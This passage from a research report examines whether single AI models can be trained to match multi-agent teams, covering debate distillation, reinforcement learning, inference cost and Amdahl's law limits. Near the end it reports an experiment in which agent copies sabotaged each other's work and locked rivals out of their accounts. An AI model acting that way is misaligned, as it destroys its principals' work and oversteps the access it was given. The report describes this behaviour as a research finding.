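The sum increases with the probability the student assigns to each token of the trace, given the question and the tokens before it. The last term increases with the probability the student assigns to the correct answer, given the whole trace.

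Another method trains the student on up to three solutions to the same question and averages the imitation objective over them. The 72-billion-parameter model selects solutions that reach the same answer in different ways, such as by breaking the problem down in a different order. This is meant to teach the student several ways to solve a problem so that it doesn't memorise one.

The most elaborate method uses reinforcement learning. A process reward model, $R_\phi$, learns to score individual reasoning steps, with higher scores for steps that agree with the debate's consensus than for competing steps by other agents. The student then writes a group of solutions to each question, and $R_\phi$ scores them. Solution $o_i$ gets the training signal

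$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_\phi(o_i) - \mu_R}{\sigma_R},$$

where the average score in the solution's group is $\mu_R$, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely those scores vary, is $\sigma_R$. Training makes solutions with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. For an 8-billion-parameter student, this took eight high-end GPUs about 20 hours, while plain imitation took one GPU about six hours. Neither figure includes the cost of running the debates.

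Training improved the single model by 4.8% on average, which left it slightly behind the full debate. The average gain was 4–6% on the kind of question the model had trained on and 1–3% on other kinds. Some skills carried over to quite different tasks. For example, after training only on GSM8K, Qwen3-8B improved from 14.9 to 17.8 on a measure of how closely its meeting summaries matched reference summaries.

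The students also changed how they reasoned. An automatic judge scored how well the models checked intermediate steps, and the average rose from 2.41 for the untrained model to 4.07 after training with the reinforcement-learning method. Accuracy is a better guide to what the model learned, though, because a model can write more checks without catching more errors.

A student's size limits how much it can learn from a team. When *AgentArk* increased the number of debaters from 5 to 10 and 20, an 8-billion-parameter student improved a little each time, but a 0.6-billion-parameter student stopped improving and sometimes got worse. Larger debates produce longer and more varied reasoning, which a small network has fewer parameters to represent. If a trace depends on a step that the student cannot carry out reliably, the student may learn to write something that looks like the step but is wrong.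 This limit matters less for predicting a developer's next flagship model, which is rarely much smaller than the last one, but it makes a large model's team a poor guide to what small models will do.

### How much of the gain came from the debate

The 4.8% average covers students that had very different amounts to learn from their teachers. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K after training with the reinforcement-learning method, averaged over the four sets of training questions.

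| Student | Before training | After learning from a Qwen3-8B team | After learning from a Qwen3-32B team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 88.2% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.3% | 75.7% | 76.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 51.1% | 52.3% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1% | 69.7% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.9% | 42.5% | 42.6% |

The larger teacher helped every student more. Gemma-7B gained 12 points from it, and the other four gained an average of 0.9. Gemma-7B started far behind even a single copy of Qwen3-8B, so it could probably have learned a lot from one teacher alone. When it simply imitated the Qwen3-8B team's solutions to MetaMathQA problems, its GSM8K score rose to 75.3%.

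The preview argument is about a model that learns from a team of its own copies. The closest case in *AgentArk* is Qwen3-8B learning from a Qwen3-8B team. The model gained 0.25 points, or about three more correct answers on a test of 1,319 questions, which could easily be due to chance. The two imitation methods instead lowered its average score, to 87.2% with single traces and 86.8% with varied ones. This is a weak test, because a model that already gets 88% of the questions right has little room to improve.

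The reasoning in the traces seems to matter. When students trained on GSM8K's correct answers without reasoning, Qwen3-8B fell from 88.2% to 81.4% and Llama-3-8B from 75.3% to 63.6%. This resembles the finding in Hex that a record of the search taught the network more than the chosen move did. These results don't show that the reasoning had to come from a debate, since one model working alone also writes reasoning.

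*AgentArk* also replaced the debate with self-consistency, in which a model makes several independent attempts and takes a vote. The Qwen3-8B student then gained less than half a point on GSM8K, compared with 0.9 points when it learned from the debate under the same conditions. That favours debate, but by only a handful of questions. In another comparison, a student that learned from its own attempts, with no team and no larger teacher, improved by 0.99% on GSM8K, against 1.62% for a student that learned from the debate. On those figures, about three-fifths of the gain was available without a team.

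Gemma-7B gained between 1.9 and 2.7 points when trained on debates among five different models from several developers, far less than it had gained from debates among five copies of Qwen3-32B.

Filtering against an answer key may explain part of the remaining gain. Without any discussion between agents, a developer can improve a model by sampling many solutions from it and training it on the correct ones. *AgentArk* doesn't measure how much its filter contributed. Its published counts come to six traces per question for every teacher, which matches the five debaters and the summariser. A correctness filter would normally remove some of those traces, so the counts probably describe the data before filtering.

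### Members that learn from their own team

In *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems*, the team members are themselves the students, with no larger teacher. Three models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters alternate between collaborating and training on their joint answers, for up to three rounds. One team consists of three copies of Qwen2.5-7B specialised in different subjects, and another consists of three general-purpose models from different families.

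The average gains mentioned earlier, 8.0% for the individual models and 14.9% for the team, come from 15 tests and several methods of collaboration. On TheoremQA, for example, a test of university-level science and maths, the three specialists averaged 27.9% individually and 30.3% in a debate. After training on the debate's output, they averaged 33.6% individually and 39.1% in a new debate. The first debate's score was therefore a reasonable, slightly low forecast of how the models would soon perform alone. The team's lead over its individual members grew from 2.3 to 5.5 points, and the number of problems that only the team could solve also rose across the rounds.

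Other results are harder to explain as learning from a better team. On MMLU-redux, a test of general knowledge, the specialists averaged 65.6% before training, but their debate scored only 55.5%. Training on the debate's output still raised their individual average to 68.2%. Copying a team that scored ten points lower could hardly have improved them, so at least some of the gain must have another source, such as practice with the question format.

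The averages also include methods that don't involve a team as this report defines it. Merging combines the members' weights into a single model, and routing sends each question to the member likely to answer it best. The specialists' final scores were higher with routing (53.4) and merging (52.7) than with debate (50.3), so a teacher can be useful even if its members don't talk to one another.

Training models on a team's output can also close only a small part of the gap between them and the team. On a test of maths problems about tables, three models averaged 58.9% individually, and a system that ranked and merged their answers scored 78.4%. Training on that system's output raised the individual average to 61.9%, closing about 3 points of the 19.5-point gap. As a forecast of the models' average after training, the team's score would have been 16.5 points too high.

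Training all the members on the same joint answers risks making them alike, which would leave them less to gain from collaborating. The experiment therefore also included training on equal parts of the team's answers, the strongest member's output and the student's own output. This mixture beat training on the team's answers alone by 4.7% on average. The student's own output was meant to preserve its speciality, and the strongest member's output gave weaker models something easier to imitate than the full team's answers.

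### From a team with tools to one model

Debating maths questions is far simpler than the work of the research teams that made multi-agent systems popular, whose agents search the web, read pages and run programs. In *Chain-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) at the electronics company OPPO trained single models to do this kind of work. Their model writes one continuous text and marks its current role as it goes: planning, searching, reading a page, running code, reflecting or checking. It counts as a single agent here because all the roles share one context.

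The training data came from OAgents, an open-source team of agents. Li and colleagues recorded which agent acted at each step, what it knew beforehand and what it found, then rewrote each run as one continuous trace. They removed runs that had fewer than five interactions, gave a wrong answer or made redundant tool calls. They gave extra weight to runs in which a checking agent doubted the first answer and the team then found the right one. The final dataset had about 16,400 traces for question answering and web research.

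The student learned to imitate a trace $\tau$ for a question $q$ by minimising

$$L = -\sum_{t \notin O} \log \pi_\theta(\tau_t \mid \tau_{<t}, q),$$

where $O$ is the set of positions that hold text returned by tools. Leaving those positions out means that the student learns what to search for and what to do with the results, and doesn't waste effort learning to predict web pages. A round of reinforcement learning followed, on questions that a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model could rarely answer without tools. The reward was 1 if another model judged the final answer correct and 0 otherwise.

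The table shows the results for a student with 32 billion parameters. GAIA tests general assistants on tasks that need several steps and tools, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) consists of very hard academic questions.

| System | GAIA | BrowseComp | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B without tools | 6.8% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Same model after imitating the team | 50.5% | 10.0% | 16.3% |
| Same model after reinforcement learning | 55.3% | 11.1% | 18.0% |
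| OAgents team running GPT-4.1 | 58.3% | 13.7% | 20.2% |

The single model came within three points of the GPT-4.1 team on all three tests. On GAIA, where Li and colleagues used 103 questions, that is a difference of three answers. The single model also used 84.6% fewer tokens than the team on ten GAIA questions, averaging about 24,000 compared with 156,000.

Much of the jump from 6.8% to 50.5% on GAIA comes from giving the model tools, which the untrained model didn't have. A better comparison is with other projects that trained the same Qwen model to search the web without imitating a team. The best of these, WebSailor, reached 46.6% on GAIA after imitation and 53.2% after reinforcement learning. *Chain-of-Agents* answered about four more questions correctly than WebSailor after imitation and about two more after reinforcement learning. The projects used different training questions, so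 even this small lead may not come from imitating a team.

Reinforcement learning on final answers contributed a large share of the improvement in mathematics. Across five maths tests, a code-specialised version of the 32-billion-parameter model rose from 36.6% to 60.0% after imitation and to 78.0% after reinforcement learning. The team was not involved in the reinforcement learning stage, which added those last 18 points. It may have made the gain possible by giving the student a good starting point, but reinforcement learning can also produce debate-like reasoning in models that never learned from a team.

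The student's new abilities were partly tied to the tools in its training data. A model trained only on maths and code could use a web search tool correctly when the prompt described it. But a model trained only on web research usually failed to run code because it didn't follow the tool's exact required format.

Repeated attempts could still improve the trained model's results. When it tried each GAIA question three times, at least one attempt was correct for 69.9% of them, up from 55.3% for a single attempt. Using another model to pick the best of the three raised the score only to 57.3%. The OAgents team also improved when it ran on a better model, scoring 66.7% with Claude 3.7. A team may therefore have improved by the time a single model has been trained to match its earlier performance.

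*SolAgent* (2026) extends the approach to Solidity, a language for blockchain contracts. It has a team of agents write programs and revise them against a suite of tests, then trains a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the team's runs so that it can write secure code in one pass. A single agent can sometimes replace a team without any training. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) converts each member of a team into a "skill", which consists of a description and a set of instructions. One agent then takes over the members' roles by choosing among these skills.

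### What developers have shown they can do

The second premise of the preview argument is that developers can turn a team's work into training for one model. These experiments support that literal claim, but they cover a narrow range of conditions. The students are open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and nearly all the tasks have answers that a program or another model can check against a key. *Chain-of-Agents* scored 11.1% on BrowseComp, where Claude Opus 4.6 later scored 83.7% as a single agent. A method that helps a weak model catch up may do less for a frontier model, which has no stronger teacher to learn from.

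Training is harder on tasks without an answer key. When nobody can tell whether a research report or a business strategy is right, a developer can train on the team's output only by trusting the team. If its members share a mistake, the student model will learn it. Iterated amplification addresses this case, but the evidence for it comes from toy problems in which a program could always split the question correctly.

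An experimenter could measure the team's contribution by training two identical students on equal numbers of correct traces. One student's traces would come from repeated attempts by a single copy of the teacher, and the other's from a team of copies using the same amount of compute. *AgentArk*'s comparison of debate with voting is similar, but it covers only one student and its result depends on a few questions. If the two students in the proposed experiment did equally well, developers could still train a model to match a team's score, but they would not need the team to do it. A forecaster could also learn as much from one agent's repeated attempts.

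## Reinforcement learning and debate inside one model

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to check its steps and consider alternatives, as a team does, without showing it a team's work. Developers give the model problems with known answers, let it write out its reasoning, and reward it only when the final answer is correct. If it gets more answers right when it happens to check its steps or consider alternatives, training makes those habits more common, even though developers never told it to do either.

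Let $r(x,y)$ be 1 if the model's response $y$ to problem $x$ ends in the correct answer, and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to increase

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right].$$

The formula averages the reward over the problems and the model's possible responses. Since a success earns 1 and a failure 0, this average is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which is called pass@1. Developers used this kind of training to produce reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o-series, which write a long chain of thought before they answer.

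### Signs of debate in a chain of thought

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that these models reason well partly because they simulate a conversation between different points of view. (This is not the Kim who led the 260-configuration study.) In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". It proposed adding "deep-seated", then objected that the original contained no such idea. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base model, compared a few synonyms and picked one.

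Kim and colleagues collected chains of thought from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and four ordinary chat models on 8,262 problems in maths, science, logic and instruction following. Gemini 2.5 Pro counted four behaviours in each text. Its agreement with a human rater ranged from 0.63 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. The table shows how much more often each reasoning model repeated a behaviour within a text than the chat model from the same family did. The differences are in percentage points and adjust for the problem and the length of the text.

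| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a question and answering it | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Shifting to another approach | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Disagreeing with an earlier statement | +1.2 | +29.3 |
| Reconciling conflicting views | +19.1 | +34.4 |

Disagreement is the behaviour closest to debate, but DeepSeek-R1's difference in disagreement could easily be due to chance. It did score higher on a broader measure that combined disagreement with tension and antagonism. It also showed more of the conversational behaviours on harder problems.

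To measure differences in perspective, Kim and colleagues had Gemini divide each chain of thought among the "voices" it detected, fill in a short personality questionnaire for each voice and describe its expertise. They first tested this procedure on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Gemini assigned 82% of the text to the right person when there were two speakers, and 69% when there were four. The voices it found in the reasoning models' texts differed more from one another in expertise and in most personality traits, especially agreeableness and neuroticism, than those in the chat models' texts, but less in conscientiousness.

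These results describe how the models write. Gemini's instructions listed words such as "wait" and "actually" as signs of a new voice, so a model that often interrupts itself will seem to contain more voices. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion.

### Whether the dialogue causes the better answers

Kim and colleagues also used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the reasoning models' higher accuracy came through these behaviours. The estimated contribution of behaviour $k$ is $\lambda_k\delta_k$, where $\lambda_k$ is how many more instances of it the reasoning models produce and $\delta_k$ is the change in accuracy associated with each extra instance. For example, if reasoning models asked themselves two more questions per problem, and each extra question was associated with one more percentage point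 of accuracy, self-questioning would account for two points of their lead.

The total lead was 26 points. Conversational behaviours, together with social roles such as asking for opinions and agreeing, accounted for 7 points directly and 1 more by encouraging strategies such as checking and backtracking. Another 6 points came through none of the behaviours measured. These parts add up to only 14 points, so the 8 points from conversation are 31% of the stated total but 57% of the sum of the parts. The full paper gives the share as "more than 20%", while an abstract of *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* on Google's research site (Kim, Evans and Lai, 2026) gives it as over 60%. The higher figure is hard to reconcile with the results in the full paper.

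Even an exact share would not show that conversation caused the accuracy. The analysis assumes that nothing else affects both conversation and accuracy, but training changed many things about these models at once. If training made a model better at noticing arithmetic mistakes, for example, the model would write "wait, that's wrong" more often and also get more answers right. The analysis would then count the gain from noticing mistakes as an effect of conversation.

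*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that, across seven model families, self-correction appeared in 21–55% of reasoning models' responses and 3–15% of comparable non-reasoning models' responses. The pattern that Kim and colleagues found is therefore not limited to two models. As the paper's title indicates, though, a behaviour can become more common without helping to predict which answers are right, so its frequency alone doesn't show what it contributes.

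Kim and colleagues tested causation more directly by changing a model's internal activity while it reasoned. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, they found a pattern of activity that usually accompanies expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". They amplified this pattern while the model solved Countdown puzzles, which involve combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with $(30-25+3)\times 4$. Amplifying the pattern raised accuracy on 1,024 puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Amplifying randomly chosen conversational patterns also helped, but only by about four points more than amplifying patterns unrelated to conversation.

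This experiment is better evidence about cause than the mediation analysis, because the experimenters changed one thing and measured the effect. But it covers only one small model and one kind of puzzle, and the accuracy figures don't control for the length of the reasoning. In one published example, the model normally stopped after a few sentences with an answer that used numbers it hadn't been given. With the pattern amplified, it tried many combinations until it found one that worked. The pattern may have helped just by keeping the model searching.

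### Training runs that reward only the answer

Reinforcement learning can produce this style of reasoning without any examples of it. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small base model, on Countdown puzzles. The reward was 90% for correct answers and 10% for correct formatting. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, while self-questioning and disagreement became more frequent. By step 120 the model was writing "we", reporting failed attempts and proposing new approaches.

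The model shifted approach more often until about step 160, then less often as it learned to reach answers with fewer shifts. This suggests that a model may first learn to debate with itself and later to skip part of the debate. The model's attempts to reconcile different views hardly increased, so it was trying rival approaches rather than combining them.

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues trained the model to imitate examples before applying the same reinforcement learning. A larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B, wrote dialogues in which two to four characters solved Countdown puzzles together, questioning and correcting each other. It wrote all the parts itself, without a separate context for each character. The researchers trained one copy of the small model on 500 of these dialogues and another on ordinary step-by-step solutions to the same puzzles, with the same correct answers.

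After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the model that had learned from dialogues solved about 38% of puzzles, compared with 28% for the other. With Llama-3.2-3B, the scores were 40% and 18% after 150 steps. Kim and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the advantage lasts. They report higher final accuracy after training on dialogues in their main text, but they write in a figure caption that the two groups eventually converge. They also found that training on Countdown dialogues helped models later learn to judge whether political claims were true, but they compared the speed of learning only with that of models that had no preparation.

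The puzzles and answers were the same, so the difference must come from how the solutions were written. The dialogues had several voices, but they also contained mistakes and corrections, while the ordinary solution that Kim and colleagues print as an example goes straight to the answer. The model may have learned how to recover from a mistake, which a solution written in one voice can demonstrate just as well. Training a third group on monologues with the same mistakes and corrections would separate the effect of the corrections from the effect of multiple voices.

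In the abstract on Google's site, Kim and colleagues claim that training on dialogues sped up learning compared with training on answers alone, even when the dialogues led to wrong answers. But the full paper describes training only on dialogues that reached correct answers. If this stronger claim is right, the model learned a way of working from the dialogues, and developers could also train models on a team's failed attempts.

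### From many attempts to one

Without examples to imitate, a model can be rewarded for a correct solution only if it finds one itself, so developers let it attempt each training problem several times. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. Reinforcement learning rewards these successes, so problems the model sometimes solves in k attempts (pass@k) become ones it more often solves in one (pass@1).

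Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether training does anything more than this. They tested base models and versions trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did better when each model had only one or a few attempts, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of maths and science questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

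Training can improve a model's first attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve even with many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10%, and with 100 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve both. After training, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises to 45%, but its pass@100 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

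Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. Reduced variety in the trained model's answers doesn't seem to fully explain the drop. When Yue and colleagues made its word choices random enough to match the base model's variety, it still solved fewer problems than the base model over many attempts.

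Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base models were just guessing. Among the hardest GSM8K problems that a base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. The base models' successful solutions to very hard problems often included reflection and self-correction, so training may make these habits more frequent rather than create them. As further evidence, the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although the researchers measured this on only two problems.

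By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled by training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation from a stronger model can add new ways of reasoning, while the reinforcement learning they studied made existing ones more reliable.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, in contrast, that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do if the training follows a curriculum. A curriculum controls which problems the model trains on at each stage, usually starting with easier ones. This could help because a model that never solves a hard problem gets no reward to learn from. If practice on easier problems raises its chance of solving the hard one from one in a million to one in a hundred, it can start learning from the hard problem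 too.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. Yue and colleagues point out that with enough attempts, even random text would contain a correct solution. A base model that succeeds once in a million attempts can already solve a problem in principle, but nobody could use that ability. If training raises the rate to one in two, most people would say the model has learned something new.

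Yue and colleagues studied only public models with at most 32 billion parameters that mostly answered in one go, and they leave open whether much more training would change the result. They suggest that models might discover new strategies if they could act in an environment and learn from what happens, as agents do.

### What each view predicts

The narrower view is that reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities reliable. This suits the preview argument, because today's pass@k then shows what a single attempt could achieve later. A forecaster could run a model 256 times on each problem and list the problems it solves at least once. Nearly all the problems that the model solves after training should be on that list. Yue and colleagues found this when they compared the problems solved by a base model and its trained version on a 2024 maths competition.

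But the list says what could happen, and most of it may not. Yue and colleagues measured the gap

$$\Delta = \text{pass@}256_{\text{base}} - \text{pass@}1_{\text{trained}}$$

for six training algorithms. On new problems of the same kind as the training problems, it ranged from 42.6 to 43.9 points. A forecaster who expected the trained model to match the base model's pass@256 on its first attempt would have been more than 40 points too optimistic. The choice of algorithm made little difference, so a better estimate would have to come from knowing how much of the gap earlier training runs had closed.

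If reinforcement learning adds abilities, it will sometimes let a model solve problems that it previously failed on every attempt. A risk assessment that relied on repeated attempts by today's model could then miss a dangerous ability in its successor. If reinforcement learning doesn't add abilities, it will rarely solve such problems on its own. Even then, that limit applies only to a particular base model. A developer's next model may start from a better one, which would make the old model's failures weaker evidence of what the new one can't do.

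### Whether the cost disappears

A single model can be trained to match a team's score without being cheaper to run. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) that most of the gain from this training comes from letting models reason for longer. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its base model.

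Let $B$ be the base model's accuracy when it writes $n_0$ tokens, and $R(n)$ the reasoning model's accuracy when it writes $n$ tokens. If the reasoning model normally uses a larger number, $n_1$, the total gain splits into two parts:

$$R(n_1)-B = \left[R(n_0)-B\right] + \left[R(n_1)-R(n_0)\right].$$

The first part is the gain at the same length, and the second is the gain from writing more. Ord estimated $R(n_0)$ by extending the reasoning model's trend line back to the base model's length. The table shows his results for the hardest problems in MATH, the science questions in GPQA Diamond and a practice version of a maths competition.

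| Test | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the reasoning model used up to 30 times as many tokens, and its operator pays for them on every run. If a single agent matches the score of a 30-agent team by writing 30 times as much as each member, its one long run costs as much as the team's many short ones.

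The long reasoning run may still be an improvement, because a team of 30 needs a way to choose among its answers, while a reasoning model chooses its own. Ord's split also attributes to longer reasoning gains that depend on training. Ord himself says that training taught the model to use the extra tokens productively. His percentages show how much of the gain would be lost if the model had to be brief, but the base model might have gained far less from the same number of tokens.

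One reader replied to Ord that comparing one generation of models cannot establish a lasting law. Two models can differ in their base model, their later training and how testers ran them, and comparing a single pair can't separate the effects of these differences. Ord acknowledges that the base models may differ, but notes that hidden improvements to the base model would make the true gain from reinforcement learning even smaller than he estimated. He also agrees that comparing successive reasoning models would be more informative, but says outsiders lack the data to do it.

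The reader also argued that long reasoning need not stay expensive. A developer can collect a model's long solutions, keep the correct ones and train the next model to reach the same answers in fewer steps. This repeats the loop of amplification and distillation, with one long chain of thought in place of the team. If this works, the cost Ord measured is temporary.

A forecaster's conclusions also depend on what the cost is compared with. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a reply to Ord from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, measures a model's cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task. Suppose an old model costs $1 to run on a task that a person would do for $100, and a new one costs $10 to run on a task that a person would do for $1,000. The new model uses ten times as much compute, but both cost 1% of the human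 price. By this measure, the new model can do larger tasks, and its higher cost doesn't show that AI is getting less economical.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also estimates from OpenAI's published results that a developer typically needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to get the gain that comes from 100 times as much inference compute. Since 10,000 is 100 squared, a single agent would need roughly 100 times as much reinforcement learning to match a team that uses ten times its tokens, if the agent's output stayed at its usual length. Ord argues that such increases were practical only because developers started with so little of this training, and that they would soon become impractical.

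Training as a whole seems to substitute for inference more efficiently than reinforcement learning alone. MIRI estimates that ten times as much training compute is worth about 25 times as much inference. Noam Brown guesses that the cost of a result like the Erdős disproof falls ten- to a hundredfold with each release. Reinforcement learning alone is unlikely to explain this, because at Ord's ratio each release would need between 100 and 10,000 times as much of it as the last. If Brown is right, most of the saving must come from other sources, such as better base models or training on the results of earlier long runs.

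## What a single model cannot take over from a team

Training can teach a model to reason as well as a team did, and later models may do so with less compute. But some of a team's advantages come from having several agents rather than from skill, and training cannot put these into a model's weights. A hundred agents can read a hundred files at the same time. One agent can have access to records that the others may not open. A team can also work through more text than fits in one context. The more a team's lead depends on such advantages, the less of it a developer can reproduce by training one model.

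### Finishing sooner

The time a team saves depends on how much of the work its members can do at once. Let $f$ be the share of a task that agents can do in parallel, and $n$ the number of agents. The remaining share, $1-f$, has to happen in order however many agents there are. If one agent needs one unit of time for the whole task, the team needs $(1-f)+f/n$, so it finishes sooner by a factor of

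$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}.$$

Amdahl's law, which computer scientists first applied to programs running on several processors, also limits teams of agents. If agents can share 90% of a task, 100 of them finish it about nine times as fast as one. A thousand agents finish it 9.9 times as fast, and no number of agents can do better than ten times, because adding agents doesn't shorten the remaining 10% of the work.

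A faster model doesn't remove this advantage. If the next model works twice as fast, a single agent takes half as long, but so does a team of its copies, so $S$ stays the same. To match the time of the old team of 100 agents in the example, a single new agent would have to work about nine times as fast as its predecessor.

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested whether Amdahl's law applies to language models. A distributed system is a group of computers that work on a shared job by exchanging messages. Agent teams are similar because each agent sees only its own context, all of them work at the same time, and any of them can fail. From this comparison, they predicted that teams would save more time when more of the work can be done in parallel. They also predicted that agents that divide up the work themselves would send more messages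 and get in each other's way more often than agents with assigned work, but would lose less time when one of them is slow.

The teams consisted of one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. They wrote a library of mathematical functions, analysed simulated data or drew an image in code. Each project had 20 subtasks and came in three versions. The last column of the table gives the Amdahl's law limit for five agents.

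| Version | Structure of the 20 subtasks | Parallel share $f$ | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 18 independent | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Mixed | 10 in a chain, 10 independent | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Highly serial | 16 dependent on one another | 0.2 | 1.2 |

In the first experiment, Mieczkowski and colleagues assigned the subtasks in advance. As the law predicts, teams gained most on the highly parallel version and almost nothing on the highly serial one. Even on the highly parallel version, the reported speed-up of 2.19 was significantly below the limit. Most of the shortfall came from the GPT-5.2 and Gemini teams, while Claude's teams were not significantly below the limit.

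In the second experiment, the agents chose their own subtasks, and the median speed-up across all versions fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so a typical self-organised team was slower than one agent. Team members edited the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's finished work or started subtasks before the ones they depended on. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Communication also took up more of the team's effort, since $n$ agents form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, or ten pairs for a team of five. As predicted, self-organised teams did cope better with slow members. The median gap between the slowest agent and its teammates was 1.42 seconds, compared with 2.64 seconds in teams with assigned work.

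On highly serial projects, teams with assigned work used 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent, on average, but were only 1.13 times as fast. In self-organised teams, token use rose with the number of agents but speed did not.

These figures come from a preprint of March 2026. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper on 18 November, and according to Frontier's *Language model teams as distributed systems* (2026), an entry in an index of new research, the published abstract states the laws more firmly than the preprint does. The preprint's weaker wording seems appropriate, because Amdahl's law only sets an upper limit on speedup, and how close a team came to it depended on the model and on who assigned the work. The teams were also small and were given a list of which subtasks depended on which, which agents on most real projects would have to work out themselves.

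The task sets the ceiling, and no amount of training on team transcripts lets a single agent do two things at once. But getting close to the ceiling is partly a skill that a model can improve.

### Information and permissions that stay separate

Training can't give a model a hospital's record of a patient who arrived this morning, or permission to open it. A user can give a single agent both, unless the information has several owners who won't share it with each other. Even with a better model, two companies negotiating a contract will each want their own agent, and a bank may not want the agent that requests payments to be able to approve them.

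How well agents combine information they hold separately depends on the model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) includes an experiment with "hidden profiles", a design from research on human groups. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and each agent also knew something the others didn't. They discussed the choice, then voted.

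Over 400 runs per model, groups of most models chose correctly in 17–36% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Groups of Claude Mythos 5, the strongest model in the comparison, chose correctly in about 85%. The weaker groups failed because their members either kept their private facts to themselves or gave way once the others seemed to agree. The decision itself was not too hard, since a single agent with all the facts scored near 100% on every model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's debating agents had failed in a similar way, but they ran on a small model, and the new results show the problem in much stronger ones.

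When nobody is allowed to put all the facts into one context, the single agent that scores near 100% can't be used, so its score is a poor predictor of what the next system will achieve. A better predictor would be how well copies of the next model share the information they are allowed to share.

Agents that work for different people can also receive incompatible instructions. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies soon began sabotaging each other's work, and some locked the others out of their accounts. One agent that received all three instructions could have noticed the contradiction and asked which to follow, but the three separate agents discovered it only when their work conflicted. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet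 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or stayed unresolved. Mythos-class models were also better at winning the conflict, and often locked out their rivals before making peace.

Abilities can also be privately owned. *The Wealth of Agents* simulated a population of software developers by having language models specify and build agents. Specialists that each scored 35% or less on GAIA, a test of general assistants, reached 70% when an orchestrating agent divided tasks among them. This score was 12 points above the median general-purpose system and 3 points above the best one, although each general-purpose system had several times the development budget of a specialist.

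However, a single developer might be able to copy this result. All the agents ran on GPT-5.2 or the smaller GPT-5-mini, so the specialists differed in their tools and instructions, not in special training. A single developer would be unable to match the gain only if the specialists' owners kept those tools, or the data behind them, to themselves. The gain also depended on tasks that needed several skills. On SealQA, where every task is a web search, the combined system could do worse than a single developer's system and cost more.

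### More material than one context holds

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' theorem shows that one agent can do any team's work if its context holds everything the team reads and writes. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argues that this condition often fails in practice. Its example is Claude's Research feature, whose team of agents used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent. Models of the time could not have made good use of so much text in one context. Even a large enough context window may not solve the problem, because a model can confuse similar passages, such as different versions of the same code.

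Separate contexts also save memory and computation. As a model writes each token, it looks back over everything already in its context. Suppose a task has five independent parts, each taking $L$ tokens. A model that does them in one text looks back over about

$$\frac{(5L)^2}{2} = 12.5L^2$$

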